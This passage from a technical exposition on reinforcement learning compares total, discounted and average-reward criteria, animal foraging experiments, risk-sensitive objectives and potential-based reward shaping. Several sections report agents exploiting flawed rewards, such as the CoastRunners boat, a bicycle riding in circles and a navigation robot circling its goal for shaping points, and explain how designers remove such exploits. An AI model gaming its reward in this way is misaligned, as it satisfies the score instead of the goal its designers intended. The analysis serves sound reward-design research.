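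The guarantee for learning from completed options contains an extra error term because the agent must estimate rates and durations from experience. This term grows with the number of options and with the mean square of their durations. If some options occasionally run for a very long time, the agent may therefore need much more experience to tell which option has the highest rate.

Saha and colleagues' methods look several steps ahead in each update. In the four-room grid, looking six steps ahead for completed options and five for single steps reduced the error faster than looking one step ahead. They also found a mistake in earlier proofs for ordinary actions, which relied on a multi-step estimate being correct on average. In a small counterexample, the estimate is 0 when the right answer is 10, because it uses the wrong values to select the intermediate action.

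The new guarantees apply only when the algorithm updates every combination of state and option in each round, whereas an agent exploring a game sees only the states it reaches. They also require a condition on recurring states that rules out the version that ends. Saha and colleagues leave it to later work to remove both restrictions and to use neural networks and other approximations.

Even a perfect learner finds only the best of the options it has. If the designer gave the agent in the worked example the loop and the goal but no way to take the shortcut, the agent would settle on the goal, which earns 5 points per step.

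### Foraging as a test of rate maximisation

Biologists use the same reasoning to predict how animals search for food. Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) concerns an animal that feeds in patches, such as bushes with berries, and must travel between them. Food becomes harder to find the longer the animal stays in a patch. To maximise its long-run rate of finding food, it should leave when its current rate there drops to the average for the whole habitat, including travel time.

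The theorem also covers exploits that wear out. Suppose an exploit gives 10 points on the first pass, 9 on the second, 8 on the third and so on, and the agent can restore it by waiting 5 steps. The agent does best if it leaves after six passes, which earn 45 points in 11 steps including the wait, or about 4.1 per step. A seventh pass would add only 4 points, which is below that average. If restoring the exploit took 15 steps, the average would be lower and the agent should stay for eight passes. In either case the exploit earns less per step than repeated attempts at the goal, even though its first few passes earn more.

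For a habitat with several kinds of patch, *The exploration-exploitation trade-off in a foraging task is affected by mood-related arousal* gives the rate as the average food per patch divided by the average time per patch, including travel. This is the same ratio of averages as in the worked example.

The theorem predicts the direction of many animals' choices well. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* cites reports that humans, monkeys, seals, plants and other organisms follow it. The exact timing often differs from the prediction, though. In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, rats stayed longer when the delay between patches was longer, as the theorem predicts. But they stayed too long when the delay was short and left too early when it was long.

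*Rate currencies and the foraging starling* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1996) tested more directly how animals calculate a rate. Six starlings chose between two coloured keys. One key gave five units of food after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, with equal probability. The other gave the same amount after a single, adjustable delay. After every two choices, a computer shortened this delay by a second if the bird had chosen the variable key both times, and lengthened it by a second if the bird had chosen the adjustable key both times. The delay therefore settled where the bird valued the two keys equally.

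A bird that maximised its long-run rate would value the two keys equally when the adjustable delay was 31.5 seconds, the average of the variable key's two delays. A bird that averaged the rates of single trials, counting only the delay before food, would value them equally at 4.8 seconds. The adjustable delay settled at 5.61 seconds on average. At that point, the adjustable key gave about 50 percent more food per second than the variable one, counting feeding time and the 40-second wait after each trial.

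The adjusting procedure doesn't seem to explain the result. When Bateson and Kacelnik fixed the delay on the first key at 20 seconds, the delay on the other key settled at 21.77 seconds, close to the correct answer.

Bateson and Kacelnik repeated the test by varying the amount of food instead. One key gave two units after either 5 or 20 seconds, and the other gave an adjustable amount after 20 seconds. If the birds compared long-run rates, they would value the keys equally when the adjustable amount was 2.28 units, or 3.20 if they counted only the delay. If they averaged the rates of individual trials, that amount would be 5 units. It settled at 4.25. An earlier version with longer delays had failed because four of the six birds kept choosing the variable-delay key however much food the other gave. Bateson and Kacelnik suggest that the amount needed, about 21 units, may have been too much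 for a starling to eat at once.

These experiments used only six birds, too few to distinguish predictions as close as 4.64 units, which includes feeding time, and 5 units, which doesn't. But 5.61 seconds is so far from 31.5 that simple maximisation of the long-run rate describes the birds' choices poorly. They made the second accounting error and also seemed to ignore the 40-second wait, like an agent that leaves the pause after the shortcut out of its calculation.

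Bateson and Kacelnik considered whether the birds discounted delayed food because something might interrupt them before it arrived. A constant risk of interruption would favour the variable key, but it leads to exponential discounting, which doesn't match the delays at which the birds valued the keys equally. The birds had also been through thousands of trials that always ended in food. They weren't relying only on their latest experience of each key either, since the adjustable delay would then have settled near 60.5 seconds.

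Averaging trial rates may do little harm in the wild. Bateson and Kacelnik point out that it gives nearly the same answer as the long-run rate unless some food arrives after a very short time, and they chose 2.5 and 60.5 seconds to make the difference large. They also suggest that starlings ignored the wait because wild birds never have to sit still after eating before choosing again. These experiments provide no direct evidence for either suggestion.

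Sutlief and colleagues propose that many errors in choices about time come from giving too little weight to the time spent outside the option being considered. That could explain why the starlings ignored the wait, but it can't by itself explain the 5.61 seconds. The wait and the amount of food were the same for both keys, so a bird that divided average food by average time would value the keys equally at 31.5 seconds, however little weight it gave to the wait.

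## How the chance of failure enters each criterion

Total, discounted and average reward are all expected values, so each counts a risky reward only at its average. In the worked example, an attempt at the goal earns 200 points half the time. If it instead earned 100,000 points once in a thousand attempts, the average would still be 100 points and every comparison so far would come out the same, but most agents that made a few attempts would earn nothing. Liu notes in *Decision-Theoretic Planning under Risk-Sensitive Planning Objectives* that most automated planners are risk-neutral in this way, even though people's attitudes to risk matter when huge losses are possible, as with a planetary rover.

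So far, the agent has lost only the 20 steps that a failed attempt takes. Failures can also cause damage, which affects the three criteria very differently.

### Repairs and permanent losses

Suppose each failure in the restarting version requires 200 steps of repair, during which the agent earns nothing. Half the attempts fail, so attempts start every 120 steps on average. The goal's rate falls from 5 points per step to 100/120, or about 0.83, so the loop is better under average reward.

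With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal still wins. Repeated attempts are worth

$$\frac{100\,\gamma^{19}}{1-\gamma^{20}\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\gamma^{200}\right)}\approx154$$

and the loop is worth 100. Much of each repair lies beyond the agent's effective horizon of 100 steps, so the agent gives it little weight. The loop overtakes the goal only when the horizon is longer than about 420 steps.

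Now suppose that failures need no repair, but each attempt has a 1 percent chance of stopping all later reward permanently. The agent makes 100 attempts on average before this happens and earns an expected 10,000 points, then nothing. Its long-run average is therefore 0, and the loop wins. A larger prize would raise the 10,000 but not the long-run average. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeated attempts are still worth far more than the loop:

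$$\frac{100\,\gamma^{19}}{1-0.99\,\gamma^{20}}\approx434$$

The criteria give different results because each values the agent's future reward differently. An attempt earns 80 points more than the loop would in the same 20 steps, but it carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything the agent would earn afterwards. It is worthwhile only if that future is worth less than about 8,000 points. At a discount factor of 0.99, the future is always worth less than 500 points, so the agent should take the risk. The loop is better once the effective horizon is longer than about 8,000 steps. Under average reward, the future has no end, so no finite gain can make up for a 1 percent chance of losing it.

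Under a time limit, the agent has less future reward to lose as the limit approaches, so it should play safe first and take risks later. With the permanent loss, it should loop until about 3,200 steps remain and then attempt the goal until the end. With repairs, it should loop until 60 steps remain and then keep attempting the goal until it fails. The agent loses little from a failure that late because most of the repair would take place after the limit.

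| Policy and version | Long-run average | Value at $\gamma=0.99$ | Best plan under a long time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always loop | 1 | 100 | |
| Always attempt, no damage | 5 | 454 | Attempt throughout |
| Always attempt, 200-step repairs | 0.83 | 154 | Loop until 60 steps remain |
| Always attempt, 1% chance of permanent loss | 0 | 434 | Loop until about 3,200 steps remain |

The long-run average is a poor guide here for an agent that will run for only 1,000 steps. Repeated attempts would earn about 3,950 points in that time despite the risk, while the loop would earn 1,000. The average is more useful for a system that has to keep working for years.

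### Shortcuts with traps

Discounting can also lead an agent to risk permanent failure to save time. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, consider robots that might fall down a staircase or a steep slope. The designer cares most about whether the robot arrives, and only then about how fast.

Suppose a robot can take a safe route of 20 steps or a shortcut of 10 steps on which it gets trapped one time in five. It loses 1 point per step until it arrives. Without discounting, a trapped robot loses points forever, so the shortcut has an infinite expected loss and the robot takes the safe route. With a discount factor of 0.95, a robot trapped forever loses only 20 points. The expected loss is then 10.4 points for the shortcut and 12.8 for the safe route, so the robot should risk the trap. The shortcut is better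 at any discount factor below about 0.978, whether the designer penalises each step or rewards arrival instead.

Koenig and Liu show that discounting makes an agent behave as if it were optimistic about uncertain outcomes. This is why the option that took either 10 or 90 steps was worth more under discounting than one that always took 50. Discounted value depends on the spread in a reward's timing but not on the spread in its size.

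When the discount factor is close to 1, the chance of success matters more than speed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers tasks in which the only reward is 1 point for success at the end. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and takes $L$ steps on average when it does, its value is approximately

$$V_\gamma\approx p\,\bigl[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr]$$

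As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the term containing $L$ vanishes. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore maximises the chance of success and, among the policies that do so, takes the fewest steps. This holds only if success alone gives reward, so it doesn't apply to the worked example, where the loop also gives reward.

### RiverSwim

RiverSwim is a standard test problem with a small, sure reward nearby and a large reward that is hard to reach. Strehl and Littman (2008) used it to compare learning algorithms. The agent swims in a river with six positions in a row and starts at one of the two furthest downstream. Swimming left, with the current, always succeeds, and at the downstream end it gives 5 points per step. In *The many faces of optimism* (2008), an agent swimming right moves up one position 30 percent of the time, slips back 10 percent of the time, and otherwise stays where it is. At the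 upstream end, swimming right gives 10,000 points with a 30 percent chance, and otherwise the current carries the agent back one position.

The swim from one end to the other takes about 22 steps on average. For an agent at the downstream end, the two simplest policies have these values:

| Criterion | Always swim left | Always swim right |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, $\gamma=0.5$ | 10 | 2 |
| Discounted, $\gamma=0.7$ | 17 | 43 |
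| Discounted, $\gamma=0.95$ | 100 | 6,138 |
| Long-run average per step | 5 | 669 |

The small downstream reward is better only when the discount factor is below about 0.62, an effective horizon of less than three steps. Under total reward with a time limit, the agent should stay downstream only if six or fewer steps remain. The upstream reward is large enough to outweigh both the delay and the many failed strokes.

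Other versions have a much smaller difference between the rewards. *A Model-free Learning Algorithm for Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Near-optimal Regret* (2020) uses rewards of 0.2 points downstream and 1 point for each stroke to the right at the upstream end. If the current were as strong as in Strehl and Littman's version, swimming right would average only 0.22 points per step. An agent would need an effective horizon of more than about 150 steps to prefer swimming right, so with the common discount factor of 0.99 it should stay downstream.

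In Strehl and Littman's version, an agent that settles downstream has usually not found the large reward. An agent that picks its direction at random needs about 2,300 steps on average to reach the upstream end. An agent that has found the 5-point reward downstream and swims left except for one random move in ten needs more than a billion steps. Strehl and Littman report that a simple algorithm with occasional random moves fails to learn quickly on this problem. All four algorithms in their main comparison explored deliberately, and all four found the large reward. Over the 5,000 steps of their test, an agent that knew the best policy would earn about 3.3 million points, and one that stayed downstream would earn 25,000. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also notes that agents often settle on always swimming left, although always swimming right is optimal.

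An agent that has found both rewards may still pick the wrong one. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) considers an agent that can stay where it is for a small reward $\varepsilon$ per step, or travel $H$ steps to a place that gives 1 point per step forever. Staying has the higher discounted value exactly when $\varepsilon>\gamma^H$. Near that threshold, the two policies have almost the same discounted value, even though their long-run averages may differ greatly.

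Denis tested this with a learning algorithm that guarantees, with high probability, a policy whose value is within a chosen tolerance of the best. In a similar task with some randomness, travelling was optimal at any discount factor above about 0.8472. At a discount factor just above this threshold, the algorithm settled on the small reward in all five runs, after about 26 billion steps in each. At 0.85, it found the large reward in all five runs. In both cases, the difference in value between the policies was smaller than the tolerance, so either result satisfied the guarantee.

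Denis also suggests that the CoastRunners boat stayed in the lagoon because its discount factor was too low. That is possible, but the discount factor is unknown, and the explanation works only if the boat could have kept earning more elsewhere, as an agent in Denis's model can. If crossing the finish line ended the game, a higher discount factor would have made the lagoon more attractive.

### Needing a certain score by a deadline

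The spread of outcomes matters directly when the agent needs a certain number of points by a deadline and extra points are worthless. The criterion is then the probability of reaching the target rather than the expected sum of rewards.

Suppose an agent in the restarting version, with no damage from failures, needs 150 points within 100 steps. The loop can give only 100 points, so it has no chance. The agent has time for five attempts at the goal, and one success is enough, so it reaches the target with probability

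$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^5=\tfrac{31}{32}$$

If the agent needs only 100 points, the loop is the better choice because it is certain to reach the target, even though five attempts at the goal earn 500 points on average. The deadline can also favour the goal when expected reward favours the loop. If each attempt succeeded only one time in 16, five attempts would average 62.5 points, less than the loop's 100. But they would still reach 150 points about 28 percent of the time, and the loop never would.

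### The energy-budget rule

An animal that must find enough food to survive the night is in a similar position. It should choose a steady source if it can expect to get enough that way, and gamble otherwise. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule. David Stephens formalised it in 1981, after experiments by Thomas Caraco and colleagues on small songbirds called yellow-eyed juncos. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts how the birds chose between a feeder that always gave the same number of seeds and one that varied around the same average. They preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it.

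*Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard* (Banerjee and Thaker, 2025) tested the rule on 46 lizards in India. One dish always held two mealworms, while the other held none or four, with equal probability. A lizard that chooses twice and needs four worms should pick the steady dish both times. If it needs seven, its only chance is to pick the variable dish both times, which works a quarter of the time. If it needs nine, it can't succeed, so the choice makes no difference.

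On average, well-fed lizards chose the steady dish 9.9 times and the variable one 7.3 times, while lizards that had gone 48 hours without food chose the steady dish 7.5 times and the variable one 10 times. These preferences agree with the rule, but they were mild. Banerjee and Thaker didn't measure the lizards' energy reserves directly, and the two groups' changes in body mass didn't differ significantly, so it is unclear whether the hungry lizards were ever short of what they needed to survive.

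Evidence for the energy-budget rule in other animals is mixed. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes an extensive literature that gives the rule only weak support, and Banerjee and Thaker cite studies in which starving animals avoided risk or ignored it. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* reports that rats spent less time in risky patches than in steady ones with the same average reward, but only when travel between patches was short. When longer travel made food harder to get, they spent equal time in both. The marginal value theorem can't explain the first result because it uses only average rates. The energy-budget rule predicts the direction of the change, but the rats became indifferent to risk rather than preferring it.

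A later revision by Lim and colleagues, described in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, predicts that animals with very low or very high energy budgets will be indifferent to risk, like the lizard that can't succeed either way. This is sensible, but it makes the rule harder to test, because a researcher who finds no preference has to know the animal's energy needs accurately before counting the result as evidence against the rule.

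### Penalising variance

A designer who dislikes risk can subtract a penalty for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If $W$ is the total reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}[W]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$$

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, study scores of this kind for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and mention investment as an application. In the worked example, the penalty favours the exploit, because the loop always gives the same reward. Over 100 steps of the restarting version with no damage, three policies compare as follows:

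| Policy | Mean | Variance | Score at $\lambda=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always loop | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Attempt the goal five times | 500 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Attempt until the first success, then loop | 255 | 2,550 | 229.5 |

Always looping beats five attempts at the goal when $\lambda$ is above 0.008. But the agent does much better if it attempts the goal until it succeeds once and then switches to the loop to protect its score. Most runs then end with between 240 and 280 points, so the variance is small.

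To follow this policy, the agent has to remember whether it has already succeeded. Under the expected-value criteria, points already earned don't affect the best next action, so the agent can use dynamic programming, which plans backwards from the end one step at a time. With a variance penalty, the effect of another success depends on the points earned so far. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that dynamic programming therefore fails. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that standard methods can handle the average of $W$ and the average of $W^2$ individually, which gives a way to treat the two together.

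Another criterion penalises variation in reward from step to step instead of variation in the total. *A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (2022) calls this step-to-step variation the steady-state variance, which measures how far each step's reward lies from the long-run average. Jerzy Filar and colleagues studied a penalty for variable rewards in 1989, according to *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

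This measure can penalise the goal even when there is no risk. If every attempt gave exactly 100 points, the agent's total after any number of attempts would be certain. But the agent would earn nothing on 19 steps out of 20 and 100 points on the other, so the steady-state variance would be 475, compared with 0 for the loop. With $\lambda$ above about 0.0084, the loop would score higher even though the goal gave five times as many points per step.

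## Which changes to the reward change the winner

A designer who finds an agent stuck in an exploit will usually keep the criterion and change the reward. Some changes, such as doubling every reward, can't help because they scale every policy's total, discounted and average reward equally, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Other changes reverse the ranking in one version of the worked example and leave it unchanged in the other.

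### A constant on every step

A penalty of 2 points per step makes the agent head for the goal in the ending version, as we saw under total reward. In the restarting version, the same penalty lowers the loop's reward from 1 point per step to −1 and the reward for repeated attempts at the goal from 5 to 3, so the goal still earns 4 points more per step.

| Criterion | Ending, no penalty | Ending, with penalty | Restarting, no penalty | Restarting, with penalty |
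|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 1,000 steps | Loop 1,000, goal 100 | Loop −1,000, goal 60 | Loop 1,000, goal 5,000 | Loop −1,000, goal 3,000 |
| Discounted, $\gamma=0.99$ | Loop 100, goal 82.6 | Loop −100, goal 46.2 | Loop 100, goal 454 | Loop −100, goal 254 |
| Average per step | Loop 1, goal 0 | Loop −1, goal 0 | Loop 1, goal 5 | Loop −1, goal 3 |

In the restarting version, every policy receives the penalty on every step, so the penalty can't change the gap between them. In the ending version, the agent can stop the penalty by finishing. If the designer also subtracted 2 points per step in the end state, no policy could avoid the penalty, and the loop would win as before.

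If the penalty per step is too large, the agent scores better by ending the task quickly, even by failing. Suppose the agent could also end the task in one step by crashing, for no reward. With a penalty of 6 points per step, an attempt at the goal loses 20 points on average and a crash loses only 6, so the agent should crash. The same is true for any penalty above about 5.3 points per step.

Adding points to every step favours the loop instead. With a discount factor of 0.95, the goal beats the loop by 37.7 points to 20 in the version where reaching the goal ends the episode. If the designer adds 3 points to every step, perhaps to reward a robot for staying upright, the loop wins by 80 points to 76.2.

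The constant also has to be the same for each unit of time. If the designer adds 5 points per decision in the restarting version, the loop earns 6 points per step and the goal only 5.25, because the looping agent collects the bonus 20 times in the time that one attempt at the goal collects it once.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards for progress so that the agent learns faster, and the bicycle that rode in circles shows how this can create an exploit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

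$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent therefore gains points when it moves to a state with a sufficiently higher potential and loses them when it moves back. Over a run of $N$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_N$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\bigr]=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in between is added when the agent arrives and subtracted with the same weight when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy.

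In the worked example without discounting, let the potential be 5 times the number of steps the agent has taken towards the goal, except in the end state, where it is 0. The agent then earns 5 extra points on each of the first 19 steps. On the last step it earns 100 points on average but loses the 95 extra points, for a net 5. The attempt is still worth 100 points on average, but the agent starts earning them from the first step, which makes the goal easier to learn. The loop still earns 1 point per pass.

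Without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop sum to zero, because the loop ends in the state where it began. With discounting, the total for a single lap may be positive. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the starting state has a potential of −100, a ten-step lap earns about 9.6 extra points. An agent that repeats the lap forever collects 100 extra points in discounted terms, but so does every other policy from that state. Someone watching the shaped rewards might therefore mistake the lap for an exploit. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that a loop may produce shaping reward, but no policy can raise its discounted return by looping for it.

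Shaping of this kind therefore neither adds a new exploit nor removes one that the original reward favours. In the ending version with a discount factor of 0.99, the loop beats the goal by 17.4 points, and no choice of potential will change that difference. Müller and Kudenko (2025) likewise say in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that when reaching a goal ends the episode, the incentive to finish there has to come from the original reward.

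Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the task's rewards and probabilities, potential-based shaping is the only form of extra reward, apart from rescaling, that is certain to preserve the optimal policies. A designer who knows more can use other changes. In the restarting version, for example, removing the loop's 1 point isn't potential-based shaping, but it leaves the goal optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

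Shaping does change how the agent learns. Müller and Kudenko explain that, for an agent that keeps a table of values, shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to its initial estimates and then training on the original reward. They show that even a perfect potential may not help if those estimates are badly chosen. On a 25-by-25 grid, they set each square's potential to its true optimal value, so every correct move gave a shaped reward of 0 and every wrong move gave a negative one. Agents whose estimates all started at 0 or 0.01 learned the route, but those that started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. An agent may therefore keep using an exploit after shaping, even when the original reward favours the goal.

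### Where a run stops

In a task that ends, the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't shrink to zero, and it depends on where the agent stops. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states, one with no reward and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, moving to the first yields $1{,}000\gamma$ and moving to the second yields $100+10\gamma$. The agent therefore chooses the first, which gives no reward of its own, at any discount factor above about 0.1.

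Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops. He had previously suggested cancelling the extra reward on the final step instead, but this lets the agent keep the extra reward from earlier steps. In the worked example, the agent would keep the 95 points for progress even after a failed attempt.

The condition also covers time limits. Suppose the agent has only 10 steps, too few to finish an attempt, so it should loop for 10 points. With 5 extra points for each step of progress, it could earn 50 by heading for a goal it can't reach. If the potential falls to zero at the limit, the agent loses on the tenth step the 45 points it gained in the first nine, and looping is better again. The state where the time limit ends one run can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it.

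Grześ's condition also explains why a constant penalty can change the winner. Müller and Kudenko note that adding $c$ to every step is the same as shaping with a constant potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$, except that the potential has to be zero in the end state. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 points per step corresponds to a potential of 40. Shaping would therefore subtract 40 points on the agent's final step, which is the discounted total of a 2-point penalty on every step from then on. An ordinary penalty subtracts only 2 points on that step, and the difference is the agent's incentive to finish.

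The potential may change during training. Bahrpeyma explains that the terms still cancel if each step uses the potential at the time the agent leaves one state and the potential at the time it arrives at the next. The cancellation can fail in programs that store past steps and learn from them again later, if they update the potential for the arrival but keep the old one for the departure.

Some useful bonuses, such as a reward for visiting unfamiliar states, don't have the form of a potential difference. Bahrpeyma describes a correction called Generalized Reward Matching, which subtracts every bonus before the episode ends and increases the amount subtracted to offset any discounting. The bonus can still encourage the agent early on, but it adds nothing to the agent's return.

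### Shaping under average reward

For average reward, the designer uses the same formula with $\gamma=1$. After $T$ steps, shaping has added $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ to the total. Divided by $T$, this difference goes to zero as $T$ grows, so shaping doesn't change any policy's gain, as *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows.

Shaping can change which policy wins when gains are tied, because it changes each policy's bias. The change equals the average potential of the states the policy visits in the long run, minus the potential of the starting state. In the restarting version with an 80-step wait, the loop and the goal both have a gain of 1, and the goal wins on bias by 30.5 to 0. If the designer gives each waiting state a potential of −50 and all other states a potential of 0, the goal's bias falls by 40 to −9.5, because the agent spends 80 percent of each cycle waiting.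 The loop then wins the tie. Discounted shaping that uses the agent's own $\gamma$ would not change the winner, however close $\gamma$ was to 1.

A potential can depend on the action as well as the state, but then the agent can't just choose the action with the highest shaped value. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) uses such potentials under average reward. Its agent learns the shaped values and adds the potential back before choosing an action, which recovers the optimal policy of the original task.

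### A navigator that kept returning to the goal

In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) encountered an exploit that potential-based shaping would have prevented. They trained a simulated robot to find where a photograph had been taken and then issue a stop command. Following earlier work, they gave the robot extra reward for turning towards the goal, but only within a certain radius of it.

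The robot kept entering the radius, turning to face the goal, leaving and turning away again, without ever stopping. It earned points for turning towards the goal inside the radius and lost none for turning away outside it. Yadav and colleagues suggest that nobody had noticed the problem before because it appears only when training at sufficient scale.

The corrected reward uses an angle defined for every position. Inside the radius, it is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the goal. Outside, it is always $\pi$ radians, as if the robot had its back to the goal. At each step, the reward is the decrease in this angle. The robot can gain at most $\pi$ points by entering the radius and facing the goal, and it loses whatever it has gained when it leaves.

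With the new reward, the robots no longer used the exploit. In a comparison using the same type of image-processing network, the success rate barely changed, from 60.6 to 59.9 percent. A score that also accounts for path length rose from 27.9 to 33.5, so the robots were taking more direct routes.

Yadav and colleagues describe the correction as a difference of potentials, but it doesn't meet Grześ's condition, because nothing subtracts the points when the episode ends. A robot that stops while facing the goal keeps all $\pi$ points. This changes the task slightly, in a way the designers wanted, since they also gave a separate reward for stopping while facing the goal.

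### How large a goal bonus should be

Raising the reward for the goal is a more direct remedy. If the task ends at the goal, no one-time bonus can make reaching it beat the loop under average reward. A large enough bonus can if the task restarts, but it may also change the agent's route.

Georgiev and colleagues study a robot that returns to its starting point whenever it reaches the goal and receives a bonus $B$ each time. The designer wants it to take the cheapest route, which costs $L^*$ points and takes $S^*$ steps. Under average reward, this route is at least as good as another that costs $L$ and takes $S$ steps if

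$$\frac{B-L^*}{S^*}\ge\frac{B-L}{S}$$

Multiplying out gives an upper limit on the bonus for each shorter route and a lower limit for each longer one:

$$B\le\frac{S^*L-S\,L^*}{S^*-S}\quad(S<S^*)\qquad\qquad B\ge\frac{S\,L^*-S^*L}{S-S^*}\quad(S>S^*)$$

The route that loses the fewest points must also beat any loop that avoids the goal. If the best such loop loses $\ell$ points per step, this requires $B\ge L^*-S^*\ell$.

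Georgiev and colleagues give a different formula for the limits from the two routes, but it appears to be a mistake. Under their own inequality, which is the one above with the signs reversed, doubling every cost must also double the limits, but the formula's result stays the same.

Suppose the robot can take a 20-step route that loses 20 points, take a 10-step route that loses 30, or idle and lose half a point per step. The 20-step route then earns the most reward per step only if the bonus for reaching the goal is between 10 and 40 points.

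| Bonus | Idle | 20-step route | 10-step route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −2.5 | Idle |
| 25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 20-step route |
| 60 | −0.5 | 2 | 3 | 10-step route |

With a bonus of 60, the robot takes the shorter route and loses 10 points more per trip than it needs to, because it can collect the bonus twice as often. A low bonus can instead favor a longer route. If there were also a 40-step route that lost 22 points, the bonus would have to be at least 18 for the shorter route to do as well. Below that, the robot would lose points on every trip, but fewer per step on the 40-step route.

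If no step earns points before the goal, a bonus equal to the smallest total penalty on any route to the goal always works. The route with that penalty then scores zero, and nothing else can score higher. But the designer has to know the smallest penalty to set the bonus, and finding it may have been the robot's task.

If an exploit earns points, there may be no suitable bonus. If the idle loop earned 1.5 points per step, the 20-step route would beat it only with a bonus of at least 50, but would beat the shorter route only with a bonus of at most 40. The designer would have to change something else, such as the reward for the loop.

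### The value of the end state

Grześ explains that learning algorithms set the value of an end state to zero because the agent takes no actions there and earns no rewards. Reaching an end state is therefore better than a future of penalties but worse than a future of small rewards.

A designer can instead give the end state a value of its own. Suppose that after an attempt in the ending version, the agent receives 1 point per step forever, the same as it would have earned from the loop. In discounted terms, the end state is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the goal beats the loop when

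$$100\,\gamma^{19}+\frac{\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma}>\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

This is true at every discount factor above about 0.871, as in the restarting version. The discount window no longer has an upper limit, because an agent that finishes now gives up only the 20 points it could have earned during the attempt and not the loop's later rewards.

Under total reward with a limit of $H$ steps, an agent that sets out at once now earns $100+(H-20)=H+80$ points. It could already earn this much by looping until 20 steps remained, so it has no reason to hurry or delay. Any payment above 1 point per step makes leaving at once the best choice. Under average reward, a payment of exactly 1 point per step gives the goal and the loop the same gain, and the goal's higher bias breaks the tie.

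In this example the agent receives the final reward even if the attempt fails. If the designer gave it only after a success, it would have to be twice as large to have the same expected value. Rewarding every ending is risky if the agent can end the task more easily than by attempting the goal. Müller and Kudenko similarly warn that when all end states look very rewarding during training, the agent concentrates on reaching any of them, including bad ones.

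### Rewards learned for a short horizon

The designer may want the agent to maximise total reward but have to train it with a low discount factor to keep learning stable. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) addresses this by using a second program to learn a substitute reward. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of the substitute should also maximise the undiscounted total of the original reward.

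They prove that such a reward exists for any discount factor above 0 in a task with a fixed time limit. This is possible because dividing the reward on step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$ cancels the discount exactly. With a discount factor of 0.8, the 100 points on step 20 of the worked example would become about 6,900. This doesn't work at a discount factor of 0, because the agent then ignores everything after the first step. The substitute reward generally has to depend on the time as well as the state.

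Tessler and Mannor's program learns the substitute reward by comparing recorded runs. If one run had a higher total than another, the program adjusts the substitute so that the first run also has the higher discounted sum. The agent trains on the latest version, and its new runs provide more comparisons.

In a small grid that illustrates the problem, an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a wall on the far side, but only half a point for each step in a puddle in the middle. The best route totals −6.5. With a discount factor below about 0.7, an agent trained on the original reward stays in the puddle until time runs out, for a total of −11. The substitute reward is meant to lead such an agent out of the puddle without lengthening its horizon.

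The method was also tested on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With the original reward, performance peaked at a discount factor of about 0.99. Lower values made the horizon too short, and higher values made training unstable. The substitute reward improved results at 0.99 and below but didn't fix the instability at higher values.

Reward tweaking helps against an exploit only if total reward favours the goal. In the ending version with a limit of 1,000 steps, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 heads for the goal immediately, but a perfect substitute reward would make it loop for 980 steps first, because that plan has the highest total reward.

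## Experiments that vary the criterion or the horizon

Changing the discount factor in an experiment also changes how quickly and how stably the agent learns, so a change in behaviour may come from the new criterion or from the difference in learning. The cleanest tests of the criterion use tasks small enough for a program to calculate a nearly optimal policy at each discount factor.

### Human trainers and patient agents

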